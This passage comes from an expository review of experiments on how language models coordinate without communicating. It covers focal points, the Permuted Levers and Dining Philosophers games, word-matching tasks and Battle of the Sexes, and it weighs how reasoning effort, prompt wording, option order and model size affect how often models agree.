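The players with the five codes now have to match on a rule, or at least on rules that pick the same code. They could use a second rule to choose the first, such as "use the simplest rule", but they would then have to match on the second rule, and so on. Focal points are supposed to end this kind of regress.

One reply is that players should prefer simple rules. This is plausible for the two levers, where "do the same again" is about as simple as a plan can be. For the codes, it eliminates some elaborate rules, such as taking the code whose digits have the largest product, but "first as listed", "first in alphabetical order" and "smallest number" all seem about equally simple. Which of them is simplest may also depend on how a player stores the codes. Someone reading a sheet of paper sees the codes in listed order, whereas a program that holds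 them as an unordered set would have to sort them to find a first one.

A player could instead insist on rules that leave no ties. This requirement excludes "choose an even number", which fits four of the codes, and it led the players to the middle box in the row of five. It doesn't help a player choose among the eight rules in the table, because none of them leaves a tie.

A stricter version requires a rule to leave no ties on any list. This rules out uniqueness, because many lists have no odd one out, and centrality, because a list of six has no middle item. Rules based on order still qualify. That leaves fewer rules to consider, but the players still have to choose between letters and numbers, and between the first item and the last. They also have to care whether a rule works on other lists, which a player who only wants to win this game may not. Even alphabetical order requires a shared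 language, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but, as Hayler and colleagues note, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Players might also take the code that the most rules pick. In the table this is NPH-97, which three of the eight rules pick. But a player who also thought of "last in alphabetical order" and "only square number" would find that three rules pick WGM-16 as well. The choice depends on which rules each player thinks of, and the players can't compare their lists.

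The most direct solution is to give all players a fixed order of priority. Aharon and colleagues gave models a prompt that defined the four properties and told them to prefer a unique option, then an extreme one, then a central one, and finally a unique complement. The prompt helped little. On a scale where chance is 1, the matching score of the Llama models fell from 2.24 to 2.17 on the Amsterdam questions and from 2.50 to 2.05 on the Nottingham ones. The score of the Qwen models rose slightly on the Amsterdam questions, from 1.92 to 2.08, but fell from 2.14 to 1.77 on the Nottingham ones.

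These lists contained familiar things, so the prompt may have led some models away from a good answer they could recall. The priority order is also ambiguous. For the five codes, "unique first" could mean the only code with a vowel, the only odd number or the only square, which are three different codes.

In practice, the regress has to stop at some habit that the players happen to share, and habits can differ between groups. Aharon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the Nottingham answers by property and found that GPT-oss-120B's choices were concentrated on central options, while people used every property except the uniqueness complement. A player can use reasoning to check whether a rule leaves any ties, but needs some knowledge of the partner to tell whether the partner will use that rule.

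### Permuted Levers

Hayler and colleagues designed a game in which rules based on labels should not help. In Permuted Levers, two players choose among five levers for ten rounds and earn 1 point each time they pull the same one. The levers are numbered, but the game privately shuffles the numbers for each player at the start and then keeps them fixed, so one player's lever 1 may be the other's lever 4. Both players know about the shuffling, but neither knows the other's numbering.

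All five levers form a single class at first, so the players match in the first round with probability 1/5. The simplest plan is to choose at random until they match and then keep choosing the same lever. The chance that they have matched by round t is 1 − 0.8^t, so the expected score over ten rounds is about 6.43 points. In self-play, with each model choosing its moves round by round, GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08. Each average comes from 50 games and has a standard error of a little under 0.4, so Grok's result is consistent with the random plan, and GPT-5.2's is about two standard errors above that plan's expected score.

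Players could derive more than 6.43. The reasoning that models wrote while programming strategies for this game shows that each player sees the partner's last lever, translated into the player's own numbering. The models that played round by round presumably had the same information. After a miss, both players can therefore distinguish two levers from the rest, the one each pulled herself and the one her partner pulled.

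The players can use this by each tossing a coin to decide whether to stay or copy their partner. If one stays and the other copies, which happens half the time, they match. If both do the same, they miss and toss again. Their expected score is 10 − 0.8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2⁹), or about 8.40.

They can do slightly better if, after a first miss, both ignore the two levers they pulled and choose at random among the other three. They then have only a one in three chance of matching in the second round, but if they miss again, exactly one untouched lever remains, and both can choose it in the third. The expected score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (1/3 × 9 + 2/3 × 8), which is about 8.67. The players accept a worse chance in one round to create a class of one, much as Haller and Crawford's players did badly early on to create a precedent. If the players somehow had fixed roles, with one always staying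 and the other always copying, they would match from the second round onwards and average 9.2.

| Plan | Expected points out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Both always stay, or both always copy | 2.00 |
| Choose at random until a match | 6.43 |
| Toss a coin to stay or copy | 8.40 |
| Try untouched levers | 8.67 |
| One stays and the other copies | 9.20 |

GPT-5.2's score of 7.24 is well below what a pair could earn without any convention about roles. But each model finished without a single match in only 2 percent of games, compared with about 11 percent for blind choice. The models may have made some use of what they saw, even if they didn't work out a good plan.

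The programs are easier to check. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that two players who both copy would keep swapping levers, and tried to prevent this. Under its rule, a player starts with lever 1, copies her partner if the partner's lever has a higher number than her own, and otherwise stays. Claude reasoned that if one player sees a higher number, the other must see a lower one. This would be true if the players shared a numbering, but each has her own. If they miss in the first round, each has pulled her own lever 1 and sees her partner on a higher-numbered lever. Both copy, so they trade levers. Each then sees her partner on lever 1, so they stay on different levers for the rest of the game.

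A pair following this rule would never match unless they matched in the first round, and would average 2 points. The programs Claude wrote averaged 2.27 when each played with itself. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a program that starts with lever 1 and copies the partner after every miss, which would also average 2 with itself. When Claude's player is paired with DeepSeek's, they trade levers in the second round. Claude's then stays and DeepSeek's copies, so they match from the third round on and average 8.4. This is consistent with Hayler and colleagues' finding that Claude scored well when paired with DeepSeek.

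Programs that Claude wrote on separate occasions averaged 9.18 with each other, close to the score for fixed roles, but this average comes from only three pairs and may be luck. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 6.54 with themselves, about what random choice would score. When Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments, the score rose to 8.36, very close to the score for the coin toss.

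### When players need different roles

In Permuted Levers, two players who both copy each other fail because they reason in the same way. The same problem arises whenever players have to do different things. If two players must choose different sides of a coin, they will fail every time if they both use the same reasoning and it always leads to one answer. Ballestero and colleagues prove that a player who chooses at random among n options can guarantee an (n − 1)/n chance of differing from the partner, and that no other strategy guarantees more. That chance is 80 percent with five options but only 50 percent with two.

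Telling the players apart is not always enough to coordinate them. Hayler and colleagues placed two agents at opposite ends of a tunnel with a narrow section that only one can enter at a time. One agent is heading right and the other left, but nothing settles which should wait. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. If the programs swap agents, both agents try to enter and the game blocks them.

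The classic problem of this kind is Edsger Dijkstra's Dining Philosophers, from computer science. Philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. Like the boxes in a ring, they all have the same position. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which computer scientists call a deadlock.

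*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave this task to copies of five language models. In each step, a philosopher could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks or wait. With five philosophers acting at the same time and unable to talk, games ended in deadlock at the following rates (ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals).

| Player | Deadlock (percent) | Range |
|---|---|---|
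| Random choice | 13.3 | 5–30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 11–47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0 | 34–74 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0 | 48–86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 59–88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0 | 74–97 |

Players who chose at random had the lowest rate, although GPT-5.2 was not clearly worse. But random players together got only 0.30 meals per step, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2.

Identical moves probably explain only part of these failures. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also counted a game as a deadlock if it ran out of time, which can happen even if the philosophers don't all reach for the same side. Ten philosophers who all grabbed their left forks would deadlock just as five would, but Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90 to 10 percent when the group grew from five to ten. So its copies must have made different moves at least some of the time.

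Taking turns removes the symmetry, because each philosopher sees what the last one did. GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama then had no deadlocks. Claude still failed in 60 percent of games, mainly because it waited too much, and Grok failed in 25 percent.

Two changes to the prompt also brought Gemini's rate down to zero when everyone acted at once. One told the philosophers to wait a random turn or two before grabbing a fork. The other told even-numbered philosophers to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, so only one of them gets it and another fork stays free.

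The second solution works only if all the philosophers follow the same rule. The reverse rule, with even numbers starting on the left and odd numbers on the right, would work just as well if everyone followed it. But if the even-numbered philosophers worked out the reverse rule while the odd-numbered ones worked out the original, all five would reach for their left forks.

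## Reasoning against direct answers when familiar options are on offer

When one option is as familiar as Paris, a model can often match its partner without reasoning. Reasoning might still help the model consider what others would say, or it might hurt by producing a clever argument for another option. In most experiments with familiar options, reasoning made little difference, and in a few it lowered agreement. But few of these experiments compared the same model with and without reasoning, and several of the results depend partly on the order of the options.

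### Raising the effort of a single model

Aharon and colleagues put the 28 questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments to more than twenty models. Their main results cover seven open-weight models: three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, and GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times for each of three random orders of the options. The prompts gave the same three instructions as the human experiments (pick, guess or match), with another language model as the partner for guessing and matching.

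With no further guidance, the models agreed more than people did when picking, and on the Amsterdam questions they remained competitive when trying to match. On the Nottingham questions, people who were trying to match did clearly better than the seven models taken together. From five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two options. When the options were winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing, most people chose money, and people's normalised score was 4.33 out of 5. The models mostly chose chocolate and scored 2.71. Their training text must contain plenty of evidence that people like money and Saturday nights, so they probably didn't lack the relevant knowledge.

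If the models had the knowledge but failed to use it, more thinking should help them agree. Aharon and colleagues tested this by varying the reasoning effort of the two GPT-oss models. They found no clear evidence that higher effort improved agreement, and sometimes it reduced it. The other prompts they tried gave the same result. In the logs, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an increasingly elaborate rationale and then simply chose the first option on the list.

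Aharon and colleagues call this an arbitrary heuristic, which seems a little harsh. The prompt didn't warn that the partner might see the list in a different order. Based on the prompt, "take the first" was a rule that both players could follow, and it would have worked every time in the game described. It failed because the experimenters had shuffled the lists. The model had arguably derived a good answer to a slightly different game, although it had also passed over a better-known answer that didn't depend on the order of the list.

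Their example of overthinking is also open to doubt. One Nottingham question offers the colours red, blue, orange, yellow and purple. When the prompt said that both players came from Nottingham, GPT-oss-120B at high effort often chose red because it is the official colour of Nottingham Forest, a local football club. This reasoning is roundabout but not obviously bad, since somebody from Nottingham might well think of the club, and copies of the model that all reason this way will choose the same colour. The example would be better evidence of harm if low effort had led to a more popular colour or to higher agreement on that question.

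### Telling the models what to look for

Aharon and colleagues also tried three additions to the prompt. The saliency prompt recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others, such as one from a different category. The all-features prompt ranked uniqueness, extremeness, centrality and the uniqueness complement. The culture prompt told the model that it and its partner were both people from Nottingham (or Amsterdam), and to consider what the two of them would like to do or have. The table shows the normalised scores when models were trying to match, where 1 is chance.

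| Prompt | Llama, Amsterdam | Qwen, Amsterdam | Llama, Nottingham | Qwen, Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Saliency | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| All features | 2.17 | 2.08 | 2.05 | 1.77 |
| Culture | 2.59 | 2.80 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

People scored 1.85 in Amsterdam and 2.18 in Nottingham. Only the culture prompt raised all four of the models' scores. The saliency prompt raised scores somewhat on the Amsterdam questions but lowered them on the Nottingham ones.

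It's less clear that the culture prompt made the models better at coordinating, because it also raised agreement when they had no reason to match. On the Amsterdam questions, Qwen's score for simply picking an answer rose from 1.77 to 2.98, higher than the 2.80 it scored with the same prompt when the goal was to match. A prompt that narrows a model's preferences will make its copies agree even when matching isn't the goal. On the Saturday night question, the culture prompt produced scores between 4.67 and 4.78 in all three tasks, so nearly all of the agreement there seems to come from the prompt rather than the incentive.

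The culture prompt brought the models a bit closer to people. Aharon and colleagues mixed 50 human answers with 50 from GPT-oss-120B and compared the mixture with human answers alone. On the Nottingham matching task, adding the model's answers lowered the normalised score by 0.87 without the prompt and by 0.49 with it.

The saliency prompt had its most interesting effect on a question that offers Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People who were trying to match favoured Florida and scored 2.88. Without a hint, the models nearly always took whichever option came first. The culture prompt didn't help, but with the saliency prompt they almost always chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States. The models scored 4.96 when they were just picking an option, meaning two answers would agree about 99 percent of the time, and 2.86, or about 57 percent, when they were trying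 to match.

So the models could find the odd one out, much as the San Diego students could when the experimenters told them to look for it. Surprisingly, agreement fell when the prompt added a reward for matching. Perhaps thinking about a partner drew some answers back to Florida or to the top of the list. On the prize question, agreement was also slightly lower when the models were trying to match than when they were picking (2.71 against 2.8), and the gap was larger with the saliency prompt (3.25 against 4.13).

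### Sixteen models with and without a reason to match

Ballestero and colleagues asked twelve open-ended questions, such as "name a flower" or "name a month", without listing options, so none came first. Sixteen models answered each question 50 times in each of three conditions. Online, 301 people in the United States answered the same questions, each person in only one condition. In the first condition, any valid answer would do. In the second, players gained by giving the same answer as their partner, and in the third, by giving a different one.

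The next table gives the average agreement rates in percent. Low agreement is the goal in the last column. The two rows for reasoning ability average the rates that Ballestero and colleagues report for each model, with models grouped by the paper's labels.

| Players | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
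| Two different models | 37 | 53 | 9 |
| Copies, 11 reasoning models | 55 | 72 | 24 |
| Copies, 5 non-reasoning models | 66 | 72 | 34 |

Reasoning and non-reasoning models were equally good at matching. The reasoning models agreed less when any answer would do, and they were better at giving different answers. Both differences were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The reasoning models started from a lower base and gained about 17 points when they had a reason to match, compared with about 7 for the others. This could count in favour of reasoning, but the prompt that asked for any valid answer didn't include the instruction to think thoroughly, so the gain could come from the incentive, the extra thinking or both.

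The label "reasoning model" is also a poor guide to which models wrote out any reasoning. Ballestero and colleagues counted each model's sentences of reasoning. The rough averages below are those counts divided by the 600 answers in each condition.

| Model | Label | Sentences, any answer | Sentences, matching | Agreement, any answer (percent) | Agreement, matching (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
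| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 0 | 0 | 54 | 74 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Reasoning | 0.5 | 0.2 | 92 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Non-reasoning | 0 | 3 | 68 | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Non-reasoning | 0 | 5 | 71 | 66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Reasoning | 0 | 7 | 89 | 79 |
| Phi-4 | Non-reasoning | 0 | 4 | 69 | 65 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | Reasoning | 150 | 217 | 59 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 11 | 68 | 65 | 75 |
| Qwen3 32B | Reasoning | 17 | 60 | 37 | 65 |

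GPT-4o wrote no reasoning, yet its agreement rate rose by 20 points when it had a reason to match. It ended up one point below DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 68 sentences per answer. Gemma 3 27B had the highest agreement and is labelled a reasoning model, but it wrote almost no reasoning. If it were counted as a non-reasoning model, the averages for matching would be about 70 percent for the reasoning models and 76 percent for the others.

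Agreement fell in three models when the prompt asked them to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 went from writing essentially no reasoning to writing several sentences, and lost between 4 and 10 points. Llama 3.3 went through the same change but gained 13 points, so reasoning alone may not explain the losses. They may also be partly noise, particularly the smaller ones.

Phi-4 and Phi-4 Reasoning are the best matched pair, because Phi-4 Reasoning is a version of Phi-4 that Microsoft trained further to reason. It agreed with itself less often than Phi-4 when any answer would do (59 against 69 percent) and more often when trying to match (74 against 65 percent). This suggests that long reasoning can make a model's answers less consistent when it has no particular aim, and that aiming to match a partner can make them consistent again. The comparison covers only one pair of models,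 though, and Ballestero and colleagues excluded about 9 percent of Phi-4 Reasoning's answers across all conditions because they couldn't identify a clear choice.

In some cases, the incentive to match also changed which answer the models chose. Asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 6 percent of the time, but they chose it 79 percent of the time when trying to match. For a letter of the alphabet, they moved to "e" (50 percent) and "a" (46 percent). This may be because two sensible rules give different answers, since "a" comes first in the alphabet and "e" is the most common letter in English text. People had less trouble, and 73 percent of those trying to match chose "a".

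People had a different advantage on the question about months, because they could use the date on which they were all playing. The most common answer among those trying to match was November, with 36 percent, probably because they took part on 24 November. The models' most common answer was January, which is also prominent, with 51 percent.

Ballestero and colleagues also had another model classify the reasoning by the kind of salience it relied on. The share of answers whose reasoning considered what a partner would choose, or what would stand out to anyone trying to coordinate, rose by 68 percentage points between the first condition and the second, but agreement rose by only 14 points. Much of the new reasoning about partners must have led to an answer the model would have given anyway, or to one that its copy didn't share.

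### When the players want different things

None of this directly compares the same model with and without written reasoning. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) makes that comparison for four models from the Llama and Qwen families. One of the games it uses is Battle of the Sexes, in which player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go out separately. Because the players prefer different outcomes, it is not a pure coordination game.

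Two copies of a model played 50 rounds and could see the results of earlier rounds. In the direct condition they gave only the name of an action. In the chain-of-thought condition they reasoned step by step first, and in the scratchpad condition they reasoned privately before committing. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ran each combination 10 or 15 times and measured how far the players' overall action frequencies were from the nearest Nash equilibrium, so a pair that always met at the opera would score 0.

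They used the same measure for the Stag Hunt, where both players agree that the best outcome is hunting a stag together. But a player who hunts a stag alone does badly, and hunting hare is less risky.

| Game and condition | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes, direct | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Battle of the Sexes, chain of thought | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
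| Battle of the Sexes, scratchpad | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Stag Hunt, direct | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stag Hunt, chain of thought | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Stag Hunt, scratchpad | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

In Battle of the Sexes, both kinds of written reasoning moved three of the four models away from equilibrium and moved Qwen 32B towards it. If player A always chose the opera, a distance of 0.39 would mean that player B chose football in about 28 percent of rounds, and a distance of 0.14 would mean about 10 percent. The harm was substantial for the smallest model and fairly mild for the larger ones. For the two largest models with a chain of thought, the variation between runs was about as big as the effect.

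With direct answers, the pairs that coordinated chose the opera in essentially every round, even though player B's prompt showed that football would pay B more. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that player B began to assert its own preference when it reasoned. This plausibly explains the loss, because working out what is best for itself gives player B a reason to choose football that it would not consider if it simply went along with the opera.

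However, the opera was also the first action in the prompt. The models that coordinated well with direct answers may have been choosing the first label, regardless of whose favourite it was. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations in this game.

Another weakness of the measure is that it compares frequencies and doesn't count matches. Battle of the Sexes also has an equilibrium in which both players choose at random and often miss each other, and a pair with similar frequencies would still score close to 0. Qwen 32B could in principle have scored 0.03 with a chain of thought even if the players sometimes failed to meet.

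A conflict of interest can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning also moved all four models away from equilibrium in the Stag Hunt. The most likely cause there is that written reasoning leads models to take the risk into account, which they may not do when they answer directly.

Insisting on one's own favourite seems to be a common way for models to fail at Battle of the Sexes. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 two-player scenarios about risks from AI, of which 141 are Battle of the Sexes games. Averaged over fifteen models, copies of the same model matched in 47 percent of these games. Pairs of different models did about 6 percentage points better, which Cobben and colleagues attribute to copies each insisting on the option they preferred. They set reasoning to medium wherever a model offered it and didn't test direct answers from the same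 models, so the comparison can't show whether reasoning makes players more insistent.

### Size and randomness

The smallest model in the Battle of the Sexes experiment lost the most from a chain of thought, and some older evidence also links the harm to model size. *Research update*, an undated note by tbaylabs on a research blog, describes a benchmark in which instances of one model have to coordinate on symbols or text. For Llama models, a chain of thought lowered coordination below about 70 billion parameters and raised it above that. But models with a chain of thought did better than the control condition, in which they had no incentive to match, only at about 405 billion parameters.

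Between those two sizes, a model that was trying to match did better with a chain of thought than without one, but still worse than a model that wasn't trying. This resembles the falls in agreement on the Ontario question and in Claude and Phi-4. The evidence is weak, though, because the thresholds come from a single family with few sizes, and some models wrote reasoning in the condition that was supposed to have none, a problem that badly affected DeepSeek V3. According to the note, GPT-4o coordinated marginally better without a chain of thought than in the control condition, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

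Aharon and colleagues offer a more useful comparison of model size with reasoning effort, using a game called the Bargaining Table. Two players see a 9×9 board containing a square for each player and several discs, each with a value. Without communicating, they assign every disc to one player or the other. If they agree about a disc, the player they assigned it to receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20 percent of its value. GPT-oss played against recorded choices by university students. The table gives the two players' total earnings under the basic prompt alone.

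| Setting | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Low effort, average of both sizes | 53.1 |
| Medium effort | 55.1 |
| High effort | 53.6 |
| 20 billion parameters, average of all efforts | 47.3 |
| 120 billion parameters | 60.6 |

The larger model scored about 13 points higher than the smaller one, whereas changing the reasoning effort made a difference of at most 2 points. When one player followed a fixed rule of giving each disc to whoever was nearest, the pair earned 65.6, more than with either version of GPT-oss. The larger model may have been more likely to find this rule. If so, size would have helped by leading the model to a better idea, which more thinking time did not do.

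Agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Ballestero and colleagues reran their experiment on ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures available. The lowest temperature raised agreement in all three conditions, while the highest lowered it by an amount that was not statistically significant.

Temperature matters for the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers left each model at its default or recommended temperature, which was 0.5 for seven of the eleven reasoning models but only one of the five others. The rest ran at 1. Lower temperatures probably helped the reasoning models to match, so the tie at 72 percent may hide a small disadvantage for them. It's hard to be confident, because the same temperature can have different effects in different models, and a long chain of thought gives randomness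 many more chances to change the answer.

Despite these problems, the experiments consistently show that a model doesn't need written reasoning to match on something familiar. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B matched with direct answers in both of the games above, as did GPT-4o on open-ended questions. The evidence that reasoning does harm is more mixed, and is strongest for small models and for games where the players have more at stake than a match. For large models in pure coordination games, the average effect could easily be zero.

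### How much depends on the order of the options

A habit of choosing the first option can look like coordination. Suppose a model always takes the first of five options, and the experimenters use three random orders with 30 answers each, as Aharon and colleagues did. Two answers to the same order will always match. Two answers to different orders will match only if both lists happen to start with the same option, which has a one in five chance. The expected agreement rate over all 90 answers is

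29/89 + (60/89 × 1/5) ≈ 0.46,

or 2.3 on the normalised scale. This is higher than the 2.18 that people scored on the Nottingham questions, and it lies between the scores of the Qwen and Llama models. A model could therefore equal human performance without recognising a single focal point. (The score would be lower after combining several models that saw different orders.) This doesn't mean that the models' scores came entirely from habit, since they clearly preferred some options to others. But the totals alone can't show how much of the agreement would survive if each player saw a separately shuffled list.

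Cobben and colleagues tested this more directly with 180 of their scenarios that are pure coordination games. In one, the heads of technology at two hospitals must choose between two data standards, Alpha and Beta. Either is fine as long as both hospitals use the same one. The table shows how often copies of a model matched when the options came in a fixed order and when the order was random. These versions also stated the payoffs.

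| Model | Fixed order (percent) | Random order (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90 | 87 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 91 | 87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91 | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89 | 75 |
| Qwen3 30B | 88 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74 | 64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 52 |

The average fell by 10.5 points, from about 85 to 75 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so nearly a third of the models' advantage over guessing depended on the order. GPT-4o lost almost all of its advantage. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points, and sampling noise could account for a good part of that.

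Claude's reasoning in the hospital scenario shows why some models lost less than others. It chose Alpha because Alpha comes first alphabetically and because the description mentions it first. In the fixed order, both reasons favor Alpha. If the description mentioned Beta first, the reasons would conflict, and a model that relied on the alphabet could still match its copy, while one that relied on position could not.

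Cobben and colleagues also removed the stories, leaving only a payoff table with options named "Action A" and "Action B". Average success among the fourteen models they tested this way rose from about 79 percent to 97 percent. The stories apparently distracted the models, perhaps by giving them reasons to favour either option. With only the letters to distinguish the options, nearly every model seems to have chosen the same one as its copy.

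The result most favorable to reasoning among these experiments also comes from the test with random orders. GPT-4o and the two Llama models, which are not reasoning models, averaged 59 percent when the order was random. The other eight models, with reasoning set to medium wherever it was available, averaged 81 percent. These eight are also newer and probably more capable in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the difference. They also led in the fixed order, by 91 percent to 72, but the gap widened from about 19 points to 22 when players could no longer rely on an option's position and had to find some other feature that they shared.

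## Reasoning against direct answers when no remembered answer fits

Shuffling a list stops players from matching by position, but the options on it can still be famous. Reasoning can help more when no option is famous and the best choice depends on the game itself, for example on what each player knows about the other. Two recent sets of experiments test language models in this setting. In one, players try to choose the same ordinary word, and in the other they try to agree on what a light means. Reasoning helped some of the strongest models in both, but it did little for many others, and it probably harmed one small model.

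### Four words and three states of knowledge

The matching game is the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task, which Rocca and colleagues introduce in *Beyond Sally-Anne*. Two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and win if they choose the same one. One word fits the first player's profession and one fits the second's. A third fits both, though less closely, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are *fabric*, *scalpel*, *stitches* and *bicycle*. Each player sees the words in a separate random order, and the prompt doesn't explain how they were chosen.

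The game has three versions, which differ in what the players know about each other. In every version, the prompt makes clear to both players who knows what.

Suppose the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions. The tailor could choose *fabric* because it comes from his own trade, or *scalpel* to accommodate the surgeon. The surgeon has the same choice, so their answers will differ if both choose their own word or both choose the other's. *Stitches* fits both professions and favours neither, so both can choose it.

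Now suppose the tailor knows that his partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about him except that he knows her profession. The tailor has to realise that his own trade is no help, because she doesn't know what it is. Surgery is the only profession they both know about, and *scalpel* is the word that fits it best. The surgeon can reach *scalpel* by a similar argument, but she would also reach it by picking the word closest to her own job, whereas the tailor has to set his own profession aside.

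If neither knows the other's profession, both have to do this. The tailor may find *fabric* striking, but he has no reason to think his partner will. Rocca and colleagues intended the answer to be *bicycle*, which is unrelated to either job. If each player takes the word closest to their own job, they will fail every time.

Rocca and colleagues wrote three prompts for each version. The direct prompt asked only for a final choice, and the chain-of-thought prompt asked the model to think step by step first. The guided prompt asked it to think about what the other player would do, given what each of them knew about the other. Fourteen models, ranging from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, were each paired with themselves. With ten lists of words, each model played 90 games, for a total of 1,260.

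### Fewer accidental matches

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the intended word in nearly every game, both when the two players knew each other's profession and when only one did. The prompt made little difference. Most of the other models failed to meet on the intended word in more than half of the games even when both players knew. When only one player knew, these models succeeded in around 20 to 30 percent of games, and the player in the tailor's position usually made the mistake, choosing his own word or the shared one.

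When neither player knew anything about the other, nearly all the models failed to coordinate with the direct or chain-of-thought prompt, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With the guided prompt, most models coordinated in 10 to 30 percent of games. Two players choosing at random would match on some word 25 percent of the time, and on the intended word about 6 percent of the time. Failures usually occurred because at least one player chose the word for its own profession, so without guidance some models may have done worse than chance.

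Both prompts for explicit reasoning tended to reduce what Rocca and colleagues call accidental matches, which are matches on a word other than the intended one. The prompts sometimes also increased matches on the intended word, but only the most capable models used the extra reasoning to coordinate reliably.

However, an accidental match still wins the game. If a model loses four accidental matches by reasoning and gains two intended ones, its agreement rate falls, even if its choices look more principled. This may well have happened to some of the weaker models.

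The written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. In one game, only the tailor knew his partner's profession, but he chose *fabric* after writing that the surgeon knew he was a tailor. In another, neither player knew anything about the other, but the tailor wrote that his partner was also a tailor. Weaker models often contradicted the prompt when discussing what their partner knew. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently avoided such contradictions. But in many failed games, a model had described both players' knowledge correctly.

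One successful chain of thought shows how hesitant a derivation can be. A tailor who knew nothing about his partner first thought players might look for a common or neutral word. He considered *fabric* as a basic material, then noticed that *stitches* goes with *fabric* in tailoring and with *scalpel* in medicine. He chose *bicycle* because it was the only word that didn't belong to a pair.

Each combination of model, prompt and state of knowledge has only ten games. A model that succeeds half the time on average has about a 98 percent chance of scoring from 2 to 8 out of 10, so a difference of two or three games between prompts means very little for a single model. The broad pattern is more trustworthy because it comes from many models.

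The other weakness is that "direct" may not have meant the same thing for every model. Rocca and colleagues ran the models on their default settings, and some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, are reasoning models. Gemini probably reasoned before giving its direct answers, so its near-perfect score with the direct prompt is poor evidence that the task needs no reasoning.

### Whose answer counts as right

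A more basic objection is that the designers chose the "correct" word themselves. The payoffs reward any match, and nobody has tested whether people would choose the same words.

The structure of the list doesn't single out one word. *Fabric* and *scalpel* play the same part for the two professions, so structure gives a player no reason to prefer one to the other. But *stitches* and *bicycle* are both unique, since *stitches* is the only word that fits both professions and *bicycle* is the only one that fits neither. A player can see this without knowing anybody's profession, because *stitches* has an obvious link to both *fabric* and *scalpel*. When neither player knows the other's profession, choosing *stitches* because it connects the others seems about as reasonable as choosing *bicycle* because it connects with nothing.

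A simpler rule would do better than either. Both players see the same four words, so they would win every game if both always chose the first in alphabetical order. The table shows how often that word is also the intended one across the ten lists.

| State of knowledge | Intended word | Lists where it comes first alphabetically |
|---|---|---|
| Both know | The shared word | 1 of 10 |
| Only the first player knows | The second player's word | 3 of 10 |
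| Neither knows | The unrelated word | 6 of 10 |

A pair with a perfect record would get credit for only a third of its wins, and the rest would count as accidental. This rule doesn't account for what the players know about each other, which the task was designed to measure. The total number of matches is a better measure of coordination.

The choice of words may also have favoured one player. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, judged the reasoning and was the most successful player. Some of the shared words depend on a double meaning, such as *server* for a chef and a software engineer, or *school* for a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher. A model that invented these links would presumably recognise them more easily than a model from another developer. Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet formally checked how strongly the words are associated with the professions.

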